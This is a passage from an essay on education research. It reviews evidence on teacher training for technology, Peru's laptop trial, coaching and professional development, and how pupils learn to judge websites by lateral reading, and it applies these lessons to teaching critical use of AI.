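He accused the inspectors of blaming teachers for the failure. He also objected that the Scottish inspectors said the training was having a positive effect "in a number of schools" without saying how many schools or how large the effect was. The inspectors replied that his own work was "poor research". His objection to the Scottish report is fair. But the English inspectors did give proportions, which are among the best evidence for his view that classroom practice had changed little.

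The 80 hours are harder to accept as a rule, because some British teachers gained a good deal from much shorter courses. These teachers tended to be in schools that had taken charge of the training. Ofsted describes an inner-city secondary school that was unhappy with its provider and had it train a few of the school's staff, who then taught their colleagues. A high proportion of teachers finished the training. In another school, all the humanities teachers trained together at a set time each week, with the more skilled helping the rest. The Priory School in Slough, the only school that the agency approved as a provider, did all its training face to face, and the quality reviewers called it exemplary.

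Preston, Davis and Sahin (2009), in *Training teachers to use new technologies impacts multiple ecologies*, re-examined evidence from the scheme and found a similar pattern. Training inside schools received the highest ratings, and a centralised course on computers, with trainers available online, received the lowest. Ofsted also found that training that schools ran for themselves was generally much more effective than the Fund's, and that working alongside a colleague in class, which is close to coaching, was often the most effective of all.

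None of this proves that school-run training caused the better results. Schools that renegotiated with a provider probably had energetic heads, and their teachers might have improved anyway. In-house training also took considerable time at the inner-city school, where the deputy head and the staff trainers were responsible for supporting colleagues.

Richard Hill, the Fund's head of policy, told Tes that one training programme could not solve all of schools' problems with ICT and that training had to be "an ongoing process". This defence was reasonable, but the money was for one programme. Ofsted found that few schools had a well-planned strategy for training staff in ICT after the programme, and many no longer considered it a priority.

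British teachers became much better with computers in these years. By 2004 more than 90% of those Ofsted observed were competent users. But the government had also given many teachers laptops, new teachers were arriving with the skills already, and people were buying computers for their homes. Since the Fund offered its courses to everyone, there was no untrained group to compare with, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the training.

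### Peru's laptops and the 40-hour course

Peru's One Laptop per Child programme has a comparison group because the government chose by lottery which schools got laptops. Researchers followed all 531 schools for ten years. The XO laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books. The government planned to train teachers for 40 hours over one week in how to operate the laptops and teach with them, more than twice as long as Conlon's typical British course.

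*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the version of the study that a journal published in 2025. It confirms that the laptops did not raise test scores. To find out why, the researchers surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013, four years after the laptops arrived. In the comparison schools, where the government had begun sending some laptops too, 28% of teachers said they had received training on them. The share in the laptop schools was 35 percentage points higher, or about 63%. More than a third of the teachers who were supposed to be teaching with the laptops therefore reported no training, though some may have joined their schools after the course had ended.

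In their 2024 working paper, Cueto and colleagues found little evidence of progress in teachers' digital skills. Teachers in the laptop schools scored 0.16 SD higher on using the XO laptops, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and slightly lower on using ordinary computers and the internet. The XO result averages all teachers, including those who had no training, so it would understate any gain among those who took the course. But even a real gain would have been in operating one particular machine.

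Lessons hardly changed. Teachers in the comparison schools reported using computers in class for 3.7 hours a week. Teachers in the laptop schools reported 0.8 hours more, a difference that could be due to chance. Technical specialists visited the laptop schools slightly more often, but the extra visits were mainly for repairs and maintenance, not advice on teaching.

Pupils used the laptops more at home. The share who had used one at home on the day before the survey was 20 percentage points higher in the laptop schools. Use for entertainment was clearly more common, but the increase in use for schoolwork could have been due to chance. Pupils became more skilled with the laptops, but they did no better in tests of reasoning or memory, and their general computer skills improved only slightly.

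The 2024 working paper also suggested that the laptops had done some harm, because fewer pupils in the programme finished primary and secondary school on time. In the more cautious published version, Cueto and colleagues found no significant effect on completing primary or secondary school or on going to university. In their 2026 summary, the share finishing primary school on time was 2.1 percentage points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They still found that about one fewer pupil in every hundred moved up a grade each year. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), an earlier summary by the same team, notes that this result weakens after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The safest reading is that the programme did not help pupils' schooling and may have slowed a few of them slightly.

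The trial tested laptops and training together, so it cannot show what the course would have done for teachers who already had good equipment. It also cannot show how much the lack of internet mattered, although other Peruvian schools improved gradually after going online. Olsen and Thomas (2026), in *Will AI in education succeed?*, blame a lack of electricity, connectivity, teacher capacity and links to the curriculum. Lack of electricity is probably the weakest of these explanations, because almost nine in ten of the schools had power before the programme began and the government supplied solar panels where necessary.

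Peru's result is not unusual. Olsen and Thomas report that the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel, which advises governments on cost-effective ways to improve learning, reviewed more than 13,000 studies in 2023. It rated eight approaches as "Great Buys" or "Good Buys" for poorer countries, and none was a technology reform. It rated giving schools more devices without changing teaching and the curriculum as a "Bad Buy".

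### England's new subject and South Korea's textbooks

England changed its curriculum before it had trained the teachers. In September 2014 the government replaced the school subject ICT with computing, which included programming from the age of five. Many of the teachers had never written a program. Three years later the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, described computing education as "patchy and fragile". The government then committed £84 million to improving it, including training for up to 8,000 secondary teachers, and the National Centre for Computing Education opened in 2018.

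By then, pupils who had started secondary school with the new subject were in the year of their national exams at sixteen. Unlike the Fund's scheme, the centre was a standing organisation that could offer later teachers courses year after year. The order of events is a warning for AI literacy, since a government can put a subject on the timetable in one year, but the first pupils will have teachers who are learning it at the same time.

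South Korea's AI textbooks show how quickly training for a particular product can lose its purpose. The government introduced the textbooks in March 2025, beginning with maths, English and computing in some grades. They were digital and adjusted exercises to each pupil, and the education ministry had been preparing teachers to use them. In August, about five months after their introduction, the National Assembly downgraded them to supplementary material, which schools did not have to adopt.

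The companies that made the textbooks were hurt first. Park (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, an article in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, reported in November that they had laid off developers and were cutting back on hiring and new projects. What teachers had learned about running a lesson with software may still be useful, but what they had learned about the textbooks' own menus and reports was useful only in schools that kept the textbooks.

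The textbooks also taught with AI rather than teaching pupils to judge it. Kwon (2026) wrote in *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'*, an article in the same newspaper, that primary schools still taught about AI in just one unit of practical arts, a subject that covers everyday skills. In a 2025 survey of South Korean teenagers and older primary pupils, 67.6% had used AI in the past week. A national AI programme can therefore take up much of a ministry's attention and leave critical use almost unchanged.

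### Software that did the teaching

Some educational software has raised scores much more than devices alone. Olsen and Thomas describe Mindspark, a program in Delhi that adapted its exercises to each pupil. Children who used it after school, with a teaching assistant present, gained 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi. Both gains exceed the 0.20 SD that Kraft treats as large for an education programme.

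In an earlier trial of a different program in the Indian state of Gujarat, pupils learned less than they would have otherwise when the program replaced lessons with a teacher, and more when they used it outside school hours. Olsen and Thomas attribute the difference to whether the software replaced teaching or added to it. The extra practice time must also be part of the explanation, and pupils might have made some of the same gain by spending that time with a good workbook.

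Cueto and colleagues cite 13 studies of learning software in developing countries and describe the results as more positive than those for laptops, especially where after-school sessions added to teaching time. They note that evidence on software within ordinary lessons is much more limited. According to Olsen and Thomas, trials of generative AI tutors in Nigeria and Ghana both found gains, and teachers stayed present and involved in both.

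These programmes avoided the problem that made the British and Peruvian schemes fail. The software set the questions, marked the answers and chose what came next, so the supervising adult did not have to learn a new way of teaching. An assistant could keep order and help children who were stuck. Such a programme can spread without thousands of teachers first changing how they teach, provided that someone pays for the extra hours.

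Part of critical use could work in the same way. A program could show pupils a series of AI answers, some right and some wrong, ask them to accept or reject each one, and then tell them whether they were correct. People in Jones and colleagues' experiment needed this kind of feedback, and software can give it as many times as pupils need. The program could also count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, which is tedious for a teacher with thirty pupils.

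Maths exercises have an answer key, but much of critical AI use does not. Whether a claim about a medicine needs checking depends on what the person plans to do with it, and whether to let a chatbot outline an essay depends on what the pupil is supposed to learn from writing it. Pupils learn to make such decisions partly by giving reasons and hearing other people disagree, as in Scott Kern's history class. An AI tutor can also argue with pupils, but they would then be relying on AI to teach them when to rely on it.

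Pupils who practise on software might also learn to spot only the kinds of error its designers thought of. They could still accept an invented cause of a riot, for example, if the software had never shown them a similar error. A teacher can take a doubtful answer that came up in class and ask pupils how they could check it. Software could probably take over much of the drill, leaving more class time for such discussions, but schools would still need teachers who could lead them.

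## Which kinds of teacher training change teaching

Most of the teachers who will have to lead discussions of doubtful AI answers are already teaching, so they must learn how on the job. Many randomised trials have tested training for practising teachers, with mixed results. Long, expensive courses in China and the United States had no measurable effect on pupils' test scores. Coaching has worked better, but its effects shrink as programmes grow, and American schools have far too few coaches to reach every teacher.

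### How training is meant to reach pupils

A history teacher's course on chatbots can benefit her pupils only if she learns something she can use, such as how to have a class check a chatbot's account of a riot against old newspapers. She then has to try it with her own pupils, some of whom will finish in five minutes while others never open the newspapers. The first attempt will probably go wrong in ways the course did not mention, so she needs someone who saw the lesson to suggest changes. Finally, she has to keep teaching this way in the months after the course until it becomes routine.

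Kraft, Blazar and Hogan (2018) describe a similar sequence in *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement*. Group sessions add to teachers' knowledge, coaching helps them use that knowledge to improve their lessons, and better lessons raise achievement.

A one-off session covers the learning and leaves the teacher to manage everything else alone. Fletcher-Wood and Sims (2021), in *How to ensure effective CPD in schools*, expect that a teacher who learns a new technique but gets no help in keeping it up will use it for a while and then return to old habits. (CPD, or continuing professional development, is the British term for training teachers already in post.)

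Cascade training, in which trained teachers pass on what they learned to colleagues, is cheaper for the organiser but adds another stage at which content can be lost. As an illustration, if a course gets 70% of what matters across to the teachers who attend, and they get 70% of that across to their colleagues, the colleagues receive about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The people who pass the training on may also never have used it in a class, as happened with the trainers in England's IPEELL writing programme. Cascades inside a single school are more likely to work, because the colleague who ran the session is nearby to help when a lesson goes wrong.

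Governments mostly fund the weaker kinds of training. Popova (2021) found that 139 government programmes in 14 countries gave teachers less practice and follow-up than programmes that had worked in trials. The results of training also vary more than those of other education programmes. A course in Costa Rica that taught maths teachers to involve pupils more actively left the pupils worse at maths.

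### Fifteen days of training in China

China's National Teacher Training Program has cost more than a billion dollars since 2010. In *Unpacking Teacher Professional Development*, Loyalka, Popova and colleagues (2017) tested it in 300 rural junior high schools in Henan province, each of which put forward one maths teacher. They randomly assigned the schools to three groups of 100. Teachers in the first group carried on as usual. Those in the second took a 15-day course with online follow-up material, and those in the third took the same course, followed by text messages and phone calls about the online material. Half of the trained teachers also had to give a short lesson two months later in front of their principal, colleagues and two assessors, and would lose their certificate if they did badly.

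Over the school year, pupils whose teachers had taken the course scored 0.006 SD lower than the comparison group, which is effectively zero, and the trial was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 0.07 SD. The messages and the assessed lesson had no additional effect. Teachers knew no more maths than before, held much the same beliefs about teaching it and, according to their pupils, behaved no differently in class.

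The researchers blame the course itself for this. Nearly half of the materials were "extremely theoretical", and the trainers spent most of the time lecturing. One teacher recalled learning 24 teaching strategies, "none of which we felt we could apply in practice". Poor attendance does not explain it, because on an average day 93% of the teachers were there and observers found them attentive. Thirteen of the days had two sessions of about three hours, or roughly 78 hours in all. That is almost the 80 hours that Conlon thought British teachers needed, so length alone is evidently not enough.

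The course may even have harmed some classes. Pupils of teachers with a four-year college degree scored about 0.15 SD lower if their teacher went on the course, and about 0.22 SD lower if the teacher also received the follow-up messages. Pupils of less qualified teachers did slightly better in some comparisons. Loyalka and colleagues treat these results as exploratory, but a plausible explanation is that the course took good teachers out of their classrooms for three weeks. Any plan to train every teacher in AI would also take good teachers away from their pupils, a loss that is easy to overlook.

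The programme was also meant to work as a cascade, in which the trained teachers would help their colleagues improve. The researchers therefore tested the pupils of a second maths teacher in each school and found no gain there either. The trained teachers had not improved, so they had little to pass on. In interviews, teachers said they felt unable to share abstract ideas that they could not use themselves. The trial therefore did not test whether a cascade works when it starts with a good course.

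Even so, the teachers gave the programme 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction. When the researchers asked why, teachers mentioned the comfort of the training site and how well the organisers had treated them. *Does Teacher Training Actually Work?* (Loyalka, Popova and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the study, came to the same conclusion about teaching and learning. A ministry that judged its AI courses by feedback forms could easily spend another billion dollars on a similar programme.

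### Three American trials of intensive courses

The Chinese course was poor, so better courses might have different results. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, funded trials of three courses that followed the best advice of the time. The courses focused on subject knowledge and how to teach it, ran through the summer and the school year, and included meetings or coaching. Michael Garet was the lead author of the main reports on all three.

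| Trial | Training | Teachers' knowledge | Teaching | Pupils' achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-grade reading (2008) | Seminars over a year, with or without coaching | Up 0.37–0.38 SD | One of three target practices improved | No significant gain |
| Seventh-grade maths (2011) | 118 hours over two years | No significant gain | One of three target practices improved in the first year | No gain (−0.01 SD) |
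| Fourth-grade maths (2016) | 93 hours over about half a year | Up 21 percentile points | Explanations up 23 percentile points | 2 percentile points lower, generally not significant |

The reading trial covered 270 teachers in 90 schools. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Impact of Two Professional Development Interventions on Early Reading Instruction and Achievement* (2008), teachers who had coaching as well as seminars used more explicit instruction, telling pupils clearly what to do and how to do it. But the extra effect of the coaching was small enough to be due to chance, and a year after the training ended the researchers found no effects on teachers or pupils.

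Staff turnover disrupted much of the seventh-grade course. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Middle School Mathematics Professional Development Impact Study* (2011) reports that 22 of the 45 teachers in the training group at the end had not been there at the start. On average, teachers attended 77 of the 118 hours. The study measured teaching only in the first year and found that the training made teachers better at drawing out pupils' thinking, but not at using diagrams and other representations or at focusing on mathematical reasoning.

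The fourth-grade trial had the most puzzling result. About 200 teachers volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose which of them to train. Those teachers took an 80-hour summer course, met in groups to study pupils' work, and sent in videos of three lessons for feedback. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Elementary School Math Professional Development Impact Evaluation* found that they knew more maths and explained it better, as the training's designers wanted, but their pupils did not gain.

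Wei (2016), who led an evaluation team at the institute, offers two explanations in *Why We Still Can Learn from Evaluations that Find No Effects*. The courses may not have changed teachers enough, or they may have changed things that matter little to pupils' results. Wei points out that most of the knowledge and practices that researchers measured in the three trials were only weakly related to those results. An AI course could likewise teach a maths teacher how language models work without helping her pupils spot a wrong answer.

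### What coaching adds

Coaching comes much closer to the full sequence than a course does. Kraft and colleagues define it as one-to-one work on specific skills in the teacher's own classroom, at least every couple of weeks over a term or a year. They combined 60 studies, 56 of them randomised trials, and measured teaching only by the ratings of outside observers who did not know which teachers had coaches. Coaching raised the quality of teaching by 0.49 SD and pupils' achievement by 0.18 SD.

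Coaching's effect on teaching is larger than the usual gap between new and veteran teachers, which is 0.2 to 0.4 SD. Its effect on pupils is just under 0.20 SD, the threshold Kraft later suggested for a large effect. Both estimates are probably a little high, since they fell to 0.34 and 0.14 SD when the researchers adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found no effect. On state tests, which cover a whole subject and not just what the coaches worked on, the gain was 0.12 SD.

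The review also helps explain the American trials. In 16 research projects that measured both teaching and achievement, each additional 1 SD improvement in teaching was associated with only about 0.21 SD higher achievement. That link is uncertain and could be due to chance. If it is roughly right, a course that improves teaching by 0.2 SD would raise pupils' scores by about 0.04 SD, which is too small for most trials to detect.

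Courses still have a use, since programmes that combined coaching with group training had larger effects than those with coaching alone, by 0.31 SD on teaching and 0.12 SD on student achievement. A teacher probably gets more from a coach's comments on a lesson about chatbots if she already knows what chatbots get wrong. But these comparisons are between different programmes, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

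*How to Improve Teaching Practice?* (Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in South Africa that compared two ways of training primary teachers to use the same materials for teaching reading. Pupils' reading improved by 0.12 SD when their teachers attended central training, and by 0.24 SD when coaches visited the teachers in their classrooms. Because both groups had the same materials, the difference came from how the teachers learned to use them.

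The materials matter too, since even central training produced a gain, which the Chinese and American courses did not. A school that can't afford coaches could at least give teachers finished lessons on critical use instead of general principles. Education Week (2022) describes a study in which pupils scored 20 percentile points higher when their teachers' training was built on analysing lessons rather than on subject knowledge, although the researchers wrote the test.

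### The argument over hours and ingredients

By the 2010s many researchers agreed that good training should be sustained, collaborative, subject-specific and based on practice, with outside experts and willing teachers. Several governments wrote this list into their guidance. Sims and Fletcher-Wood challenged the list in *Identifying the characteristics of effective teacher professional development*, arguing that the reviews behind it rested on weak evidence.

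Fletcher-Wood and Sims object partly to the logic of reviewers who collected programmes that worked and listed what they had in common. Even if every successful programme used outside experts, the failures may have used them too, so the experts may have had nothing to do with the success. They also found programmes that had every feature on the list and failed, and others that lacked some features and worked.

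There is particularly little evidence that training must be long. Kraft and colleagues found no link between a programme's hours of coaching and its effects, and 16 of the 44 studies that reported hours involved ten or fewer per teacher. *A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence Linking Mathematics and Science Professional Development* found that programmes of 49 hours or more did no better than shorter ones at improving teachers' knowledge or lessons. These findings don't show that an hour is enough, because nearly all of the programmes were much longer than the single session that many American teachers have had on AI.

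Fletcher-Wood, Sims and colleagues proposed looking instead at mechanisms, the specific parts of training that cause people to change, such as setting a goal or rehearsing a technique. To avoid just picking features from successful courses again, they accepted a mechanism only if research on human behaviour outside teaching had shown that it worked. *Effective Professional Development*, Collin and Smith's guidance for the Education Endowment Foundation based on this work, lists 14 mechanisms under four purposes. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to critical use of AI.

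| Purpose | Some of the mechanisms | What it could mean in an AI course |
|---|---|---|
| Build knowledge | Returning to earlier material | Looking again, a month later, at how chatbots invent sources |
| Motivate | Agreeing a goal | Having every class check one AI answer a week |
| Develop techniques | Modelling, rehearsal, feedback | Watching a trainer lead the discussion, then leading it with colleagues |
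| Embed practice | Prompts, action plans, repetition | Choosing the lesson and date before leaving the session |

The team then looked for the mechanisms in 104 randomised trials that measured pupils' learning. Training added about one month of progress on average. Programmes with no mechanisms had an estimated effect of zero, and those with 13 added about two months. Programmes that served all four purposes had about three times the effect of the others. Coaching, groups of teachers who study one another's lessons, and regular discussion groups had similar average effects.

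That last result seems to weaken the case for coaching, but the reviews addressed different questions. Kraft and colleagues compared coaching mainly with schools' usual practice, never with a well-designed discussion group. A school without a coach might therefore do nearly as well with weekly meetings where teachers plan a lesson on AI answers and report back after teaching it, if the meetings include enough of the mechanisms.

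The count of mechanisms is weaker evidence than it looks because no one assigned the mechanisms at random. Programmes with many of them may have had more money or more careful designers. Fletcher-Wood and Sims acknowledge some statistical uncertainty about the four purposes and call a balanced design the "best bet". Asterhan and Lefstein (2023) doubt that researchers should look for general features of good training at all. The average effect is also disputed. In *Designing more robust experiments to improve education research*, Fullard (2023) checked 42 trials from an earlier review that Fletcher-Wood had co-written and judged only 10 to be valid tests of the review's question. Without the other 32, the average effect fell to zero.

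The mechanisms are still useful for spotting what a course lacks. China's course had plenty of hours but almost no modelling or rehearsal. A single session on AI usually builds some knowledge and perhaps some enthusiasm, but leaves out the other two purposes.

### Evidence from reading and maths

Nearly all of this evidence is about reading and maths. In Kraft and colleagues' review, 35 of the 60 studies were of reading programmes, and three-quarters of the results for pupils came from reading tests. The five studies that measured maths found a gain of 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. The gain in achievement from general coaching, on matters such as managing behaviour, was 0.07 SD, which could also be due to chance. The Annenberg Institute's *Transforming Teacher Professional Learning* notes that maths and science training as a whole has a mixed record. In one synthesis, fewer than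 half of the programmes clearly changed teachers' knowledge and practice, and only a third improved pupils' results.

Early reading is better suited to coaching than critical use of AI. Researchers have studied for decades how children learn to read, so a coach knows what to look for, and a standard test shows within a year whether the coaching worked. A coach watching a class argue over whether to trust a chatbot has no comparable research or test to rely on. The teacher may also be learning the skill along with the pupils.

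The lesson most likely to carry over to teaching critical use of AI is that teachers need to practise in their own classrooms and get feedback on it. The effects probably won't be the same size, and 0.18 SD is best treated as an optimistic figure because nobody has yet settled what good teaching of this subject looks like.

### What it would take to coach every teacher

Large programmes have struggled to match small ones.

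| Coaching programmes | Effect on teaching (SD) | Effect on pupils' achievement (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 teachers | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 100 teachers or more | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Florida, statewide, more than 2,300 coaches | Not measured | 0.01–0.03 |

Part of the gap in results between small and large coaching programmes may come from small trials that found no effect and were never published. A small programme can also pick a few excellent coaches and work with teachers who volunteered, while a large one has to recruit many coaches and send them to teachers who may not want them. In Florida, reading coaches worked with teachers of all subjects, and reading scores rose clearly in only two of the four years studied.

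Coaching every American teacher would take a far larger programme than Florida's. A coach who saw each of 30 teachers once a fortnight would have 15 observations and conversations a week. At that caseload, the roughly 3.2 million teachers in American public schools would need about 107,000 coaches, some 46 times as many as Florida had. Kraft and colleagues count more than 3.9 million teachers in the country, which would require 130,000 coaches.

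Finding enough coaches would be harder than paying for them. In a study of three schools, coaching cost $3,300 to $5,200 per teacher. At that rate, coaching 3.2 million teachers would cost $11 billion to $17 billion a year. American school systems already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training, much of it on workshops that do little. But the coaches would have to come largely from the classroom, so schools would lose many of their best teachers. The pool of potential AI coaches is smaller still. If the 9% of teachers who were getting ongoing AI training in early 2026 is representative, about 290,000 teachers were getting it, and more than a third of them would have to become coaches.

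Coaching a fifth of teachers each year would cut the number of coaches needed to about 21,000. But reaching every teacher would take five years, during which chatbots would change several times and the teachers coached first might return to their old habits. Only five of the 60 studies followed teachers for a year after coaching ended, and their results were mixed.

Kraft and colleagues think coaching may work best as a small programme for willing teachers and committed schools. They also mention a trial in which teachers with different strengths coached one another, with promising results. To teach critical use of AI, a school could start by having a few volunteer history and science teachers coach each other before asking anyone else to join.

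### AI as the coach

AI might make up for the shortage of coaches. It could review a recording of a lesson, identify moments when the teacher accepted a pupil's answer without asking how the pupil knew, and send comments the same evening. It could do this for every teacher in the country at a small fraction of what human coaches cost.

*Is virtual coaching of teachers less effective than in-person coaching?* (Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues, 2021) reports on a three-year trial with South African teachers of English as a second language. Teachers in both coaching programmes had the same lesson plans, materials and initial training. In one programme, coaches visited the teachers' classrooms. In the other, coaches kept in touch by phone calls, text messages and WhatsApp groups, and the lesson plans came on a tablet with videos.

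After one year, the two programmes had improved pupils' spoken English by similar amounts, 0.52 SD with visits to teachers and 0.55 SD without. After three years, pupils whose teachers had visits read English 0.13 SD better than the comparison group, while pupils in the virtual programme read no better than that group. The programme with visits also improved spoken English more than twice as much as the virtual one. The virtual programme lowered pupils' reading scores in their home language, perhaps because teachers spent less time on that language.

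The researchers think the difference lay in the harder parts of teaching. When coaches visited, pupils were more than twice as likely to practise reading in small groups and almost six times as likely to get individual feedback from the teacher. Coaches who visited could see the lessons, teachers trusted them more, and teachers knew someone would notice if they fell behind. Faulty technology and lack of contact don't explain the gap, since the technology worked and the coaches were in frequent contact. In the virtual programme, fewer teachers opened the lesson plans over time, and use peaked in the week researchers came to test the pupils.

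American results are more encouraging. Thirteen of the studies in Kraft and colleagues' review tested virtual coaching. Its effects did not differ clearly from those of in-person coaching, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. In *Teacher Coaching*, Evans mentions a programme in Brazil that coached teachers in 175 schools over Skype. It raised pupils' learning on average, with sizeable gains in schools that carried it out well.

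One likely reason for the contrast is that the American teachers recorded their lessons and discussed the recordings with a coach, while the South African coaches worked by phone and message without seeing any teaching. An AI that analyses recordings would be closer to the American model, while a chatbot that teachers consult would be closer to the South African one and could well fade in the same way.

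Written comments and reminders have a poor record. A cheaper version of one literacy programme, with less frequent coaching, research assistants as coaches and written feedback, had no effect. The text messages in China made no difference either. Current AI can write much better comments than a busy research assistant, and can also talk, so these results don't show that AI feedback would fail. But teachers in China and South Africa largely ignored useful material on a screen, so they may not open better comments either.

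Teachers might trust an AI coach more than a human one, or less. Teachers hide weaknesses from a coach who also evaluates them, and some might be franker with software that has no say over their careers. They would stay frank only as long as they believed no one else would see the recordings. If a principal could read the AI's reports, teachers would have good reason to record only their best lessons.

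A trial of an AI coach should compare it with a human coach, give both groups the same materials, and run for more than a year. A trial in South Africa would have found virtual coaching as good as visits, and much easier to expand, if it had stopped after one year. For critical use of AI, the trial should also check whether the software gives sound advice on lessons that have no standard test, since it might praise a lively discussion in which pupils ended up trusting the wrong answer.

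Human coaches and software could also share the work. Cilliers and colleagues suggest that teachers and coaches meet in person first, because the relationship they build might then continue remotely. If AI handled enough routine comments for each coach to support 60 teachers instead of 30, American public schools would still need about 53,000 coaches, more than 20 times the number Florida had.

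## How schools taught pupils to judge websites, and why the first method failed

Coaching helps teachers teach a method well, whether or not the method works. For about twenty years, American schools and colleges taught students to judge a website by inspecting the page closely. Researchers then watched professional fact-checkers judge websites and saw them do nearly the opposite. Teaching students to judge websites is the closest precedent for teaching critical use of AI, because in both cases pupils have to decide whether to believe a confident, well-presented text from a source they know little about.

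### The checklist method

Anyone could publish a page on the early web without an editor or librarian vetting it. Librarians responded with lists of questions for judging websites. In 1998 Jim Kapoun proposed five criteria in a library journal: authority, accuracy, objectivity, currency and coverage. College libraries put versions of the list on their websites, and the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose) became the best known. These lists are examples of the checklist method, which means judging a website by features of the page itself, such as its author, date and design.

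In *What past education technology failures can teach us*, Reich recalls how he taught pupils to judge websites as a history teacher from 2003. His pupils looked for citations, proper formatting and an "about" page. They learned to avoid Wikipedia and to trust addresses ending in .org or .edu over those ending in .com.

A polished site can pass such a test easily. In October 2014, minimumwage.com published "Denmark's Dollar Forty-One Menu", which argued that food would cost more and jobs would be scarcer if the United States raised wages as Denmark had. The table applies the CRAAP test to the article, using only what a pupil could see on that site and its named sponsor's site.

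| Criterion | What the pupil finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | A recent date, for a pupil writing an essay at the time | Pass |
| Relevance | An argument about what higher wages do to prices and jobs | Pass |
| Authority | A sponsor, the Employment Policies Institute, with an .org address and charitable status | Pass |
| Accuracy | Links to the *New York Times* and *Columbia Journalism Review*, and a page of research reports | Pass |
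| Purpose | An "about" page promising nonpartisan research by independent economists | Pass |

Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both sites. Those businesses employ many low-paid people, so they have an interest in the minimum wage. A pupil could have read every page of both sites without learning of the firm's connection to them. The firm could also easily add every feature that scores well on the checklist.

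### What fact-checkers did differently

Sam Wineburg, a Stanford professor who had spent years studying how historians read documents, and his colleague Sarah McGrew used this site in a study they reported in *Lateral Reading* (2017). They recruited ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students. Each person spent about 45 minutes on six tasks with live websites and could visit any other site. They thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens.

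One task was to compare two articles about bullying. The first came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The second came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 people that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its site had an official-looking logo, and its article had an abstract, references and a doctor's name. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but half the historians could not choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the breakaway group.

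| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the breakaway group's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving its first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find the firm | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Quality of evidence for who paid for a lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

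The times include only people who left the page or found the firm, so they make the historians and students look faster than they were. Nine students never left the breakaway group's first page.

One fact-checker looked at the Danish article for six seconds before opening the "about" page, where she found the sponsor's name. The sponsor's description of itself struck her as "profoundly not helpful", so she searched for the name in a new tab. She skipped the first four results and opened an entry on a site that tracks lobbying groups, which listed the sponsor as a front for a public relations firm. She confirmed this by following the entry's reference to a radio story. This took her a little over two minutes, and she went back to minimumwage.com only afterward.

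Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading, after the row of tabs that fact-checkers opened across the top of the screen. It means judging a website by leaving it and looking up what other sources say about it. Most historians and students read vertically, down the page, and gave weight to the features found on checklists. Seven of the ten historians commented on the bullying article's references, generally as a point in its favour.

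Leaving the page was not enough. One historian tried to look up minimumwage.com but typed the name as two words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. The fact-checkers were not always faster. Students were the quickest to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against Californian teachers' job protections, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds against the fact-checkers' 2 minutes 8 seconds. But many of the students took the name from a partisan site and stopped there. The fact-checkers read through the search results before clicking on anything, and most confirmed the name with a second source.

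The study was small, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that other sites might have produced different results and that people may search differently when someone is watching. The fact-checkers also knew much that pupils do not, including the leanings of different publications. Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did, so the habit is not limited to fact-checkers. But a study of experts cannot show whether a fifteen-year-old can learn it.

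### What American pupils could do

Wineburg's research group had reported in November 2016 that young people were poor at judging online information, and legislators in 18 states had since taken up the problem. Between June 2018 and May 2019, the group tested 3,446 high school students with six exercises (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The sample matched the make-up of the country's high school students.

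In one exercise, more than 3,000 students watched a grainy video that supposedly showed ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. A short search would have revealed that it came from Russia, but only three students tracked down the source, and just over half thought the video was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. In another exercise, 96% did not consider why a climate change website's ties to the fossil fuel industry might make it less credible.

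The students were online throughout and could have searched for the answers. *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the study, reports that scores also differed by grade level, race, parents' education and family income. A single survey cannot show what caused these results. Presumably some students had learned a checklist and others had learned no method at all, but the researchers did not compare the two groups.

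### Teaching lateral reading in ordinary classes

The same group then tested whether ordinary teachers could teach the fact-checkers' method. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high school teachers in one urban district received training and then taught six one-hour lessons over three months. The lessons were part of a government course the district already required, so pupils did not have to choose them. After a pilot, the researchers tested about 500 pupils before and after the lessons, including some in classes that did not have them.

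Pupils who had the lessons became better at judging the credibility of online material. The gain was statistically significant, which means it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be modest. The researchers also designed the test to match what they had taught, and Kraft's work on effect sizes suggests that such tests overstate a programme's effect.

In the abstract of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, the researchers call the design matched, which normally means comparing classes with similar ones. A summary on the group's website calls the analysis cluster-randomised, which normally means that classes were assigned to the lessons at random. If the classes were only matched, keener teachers could account for some of the gain.

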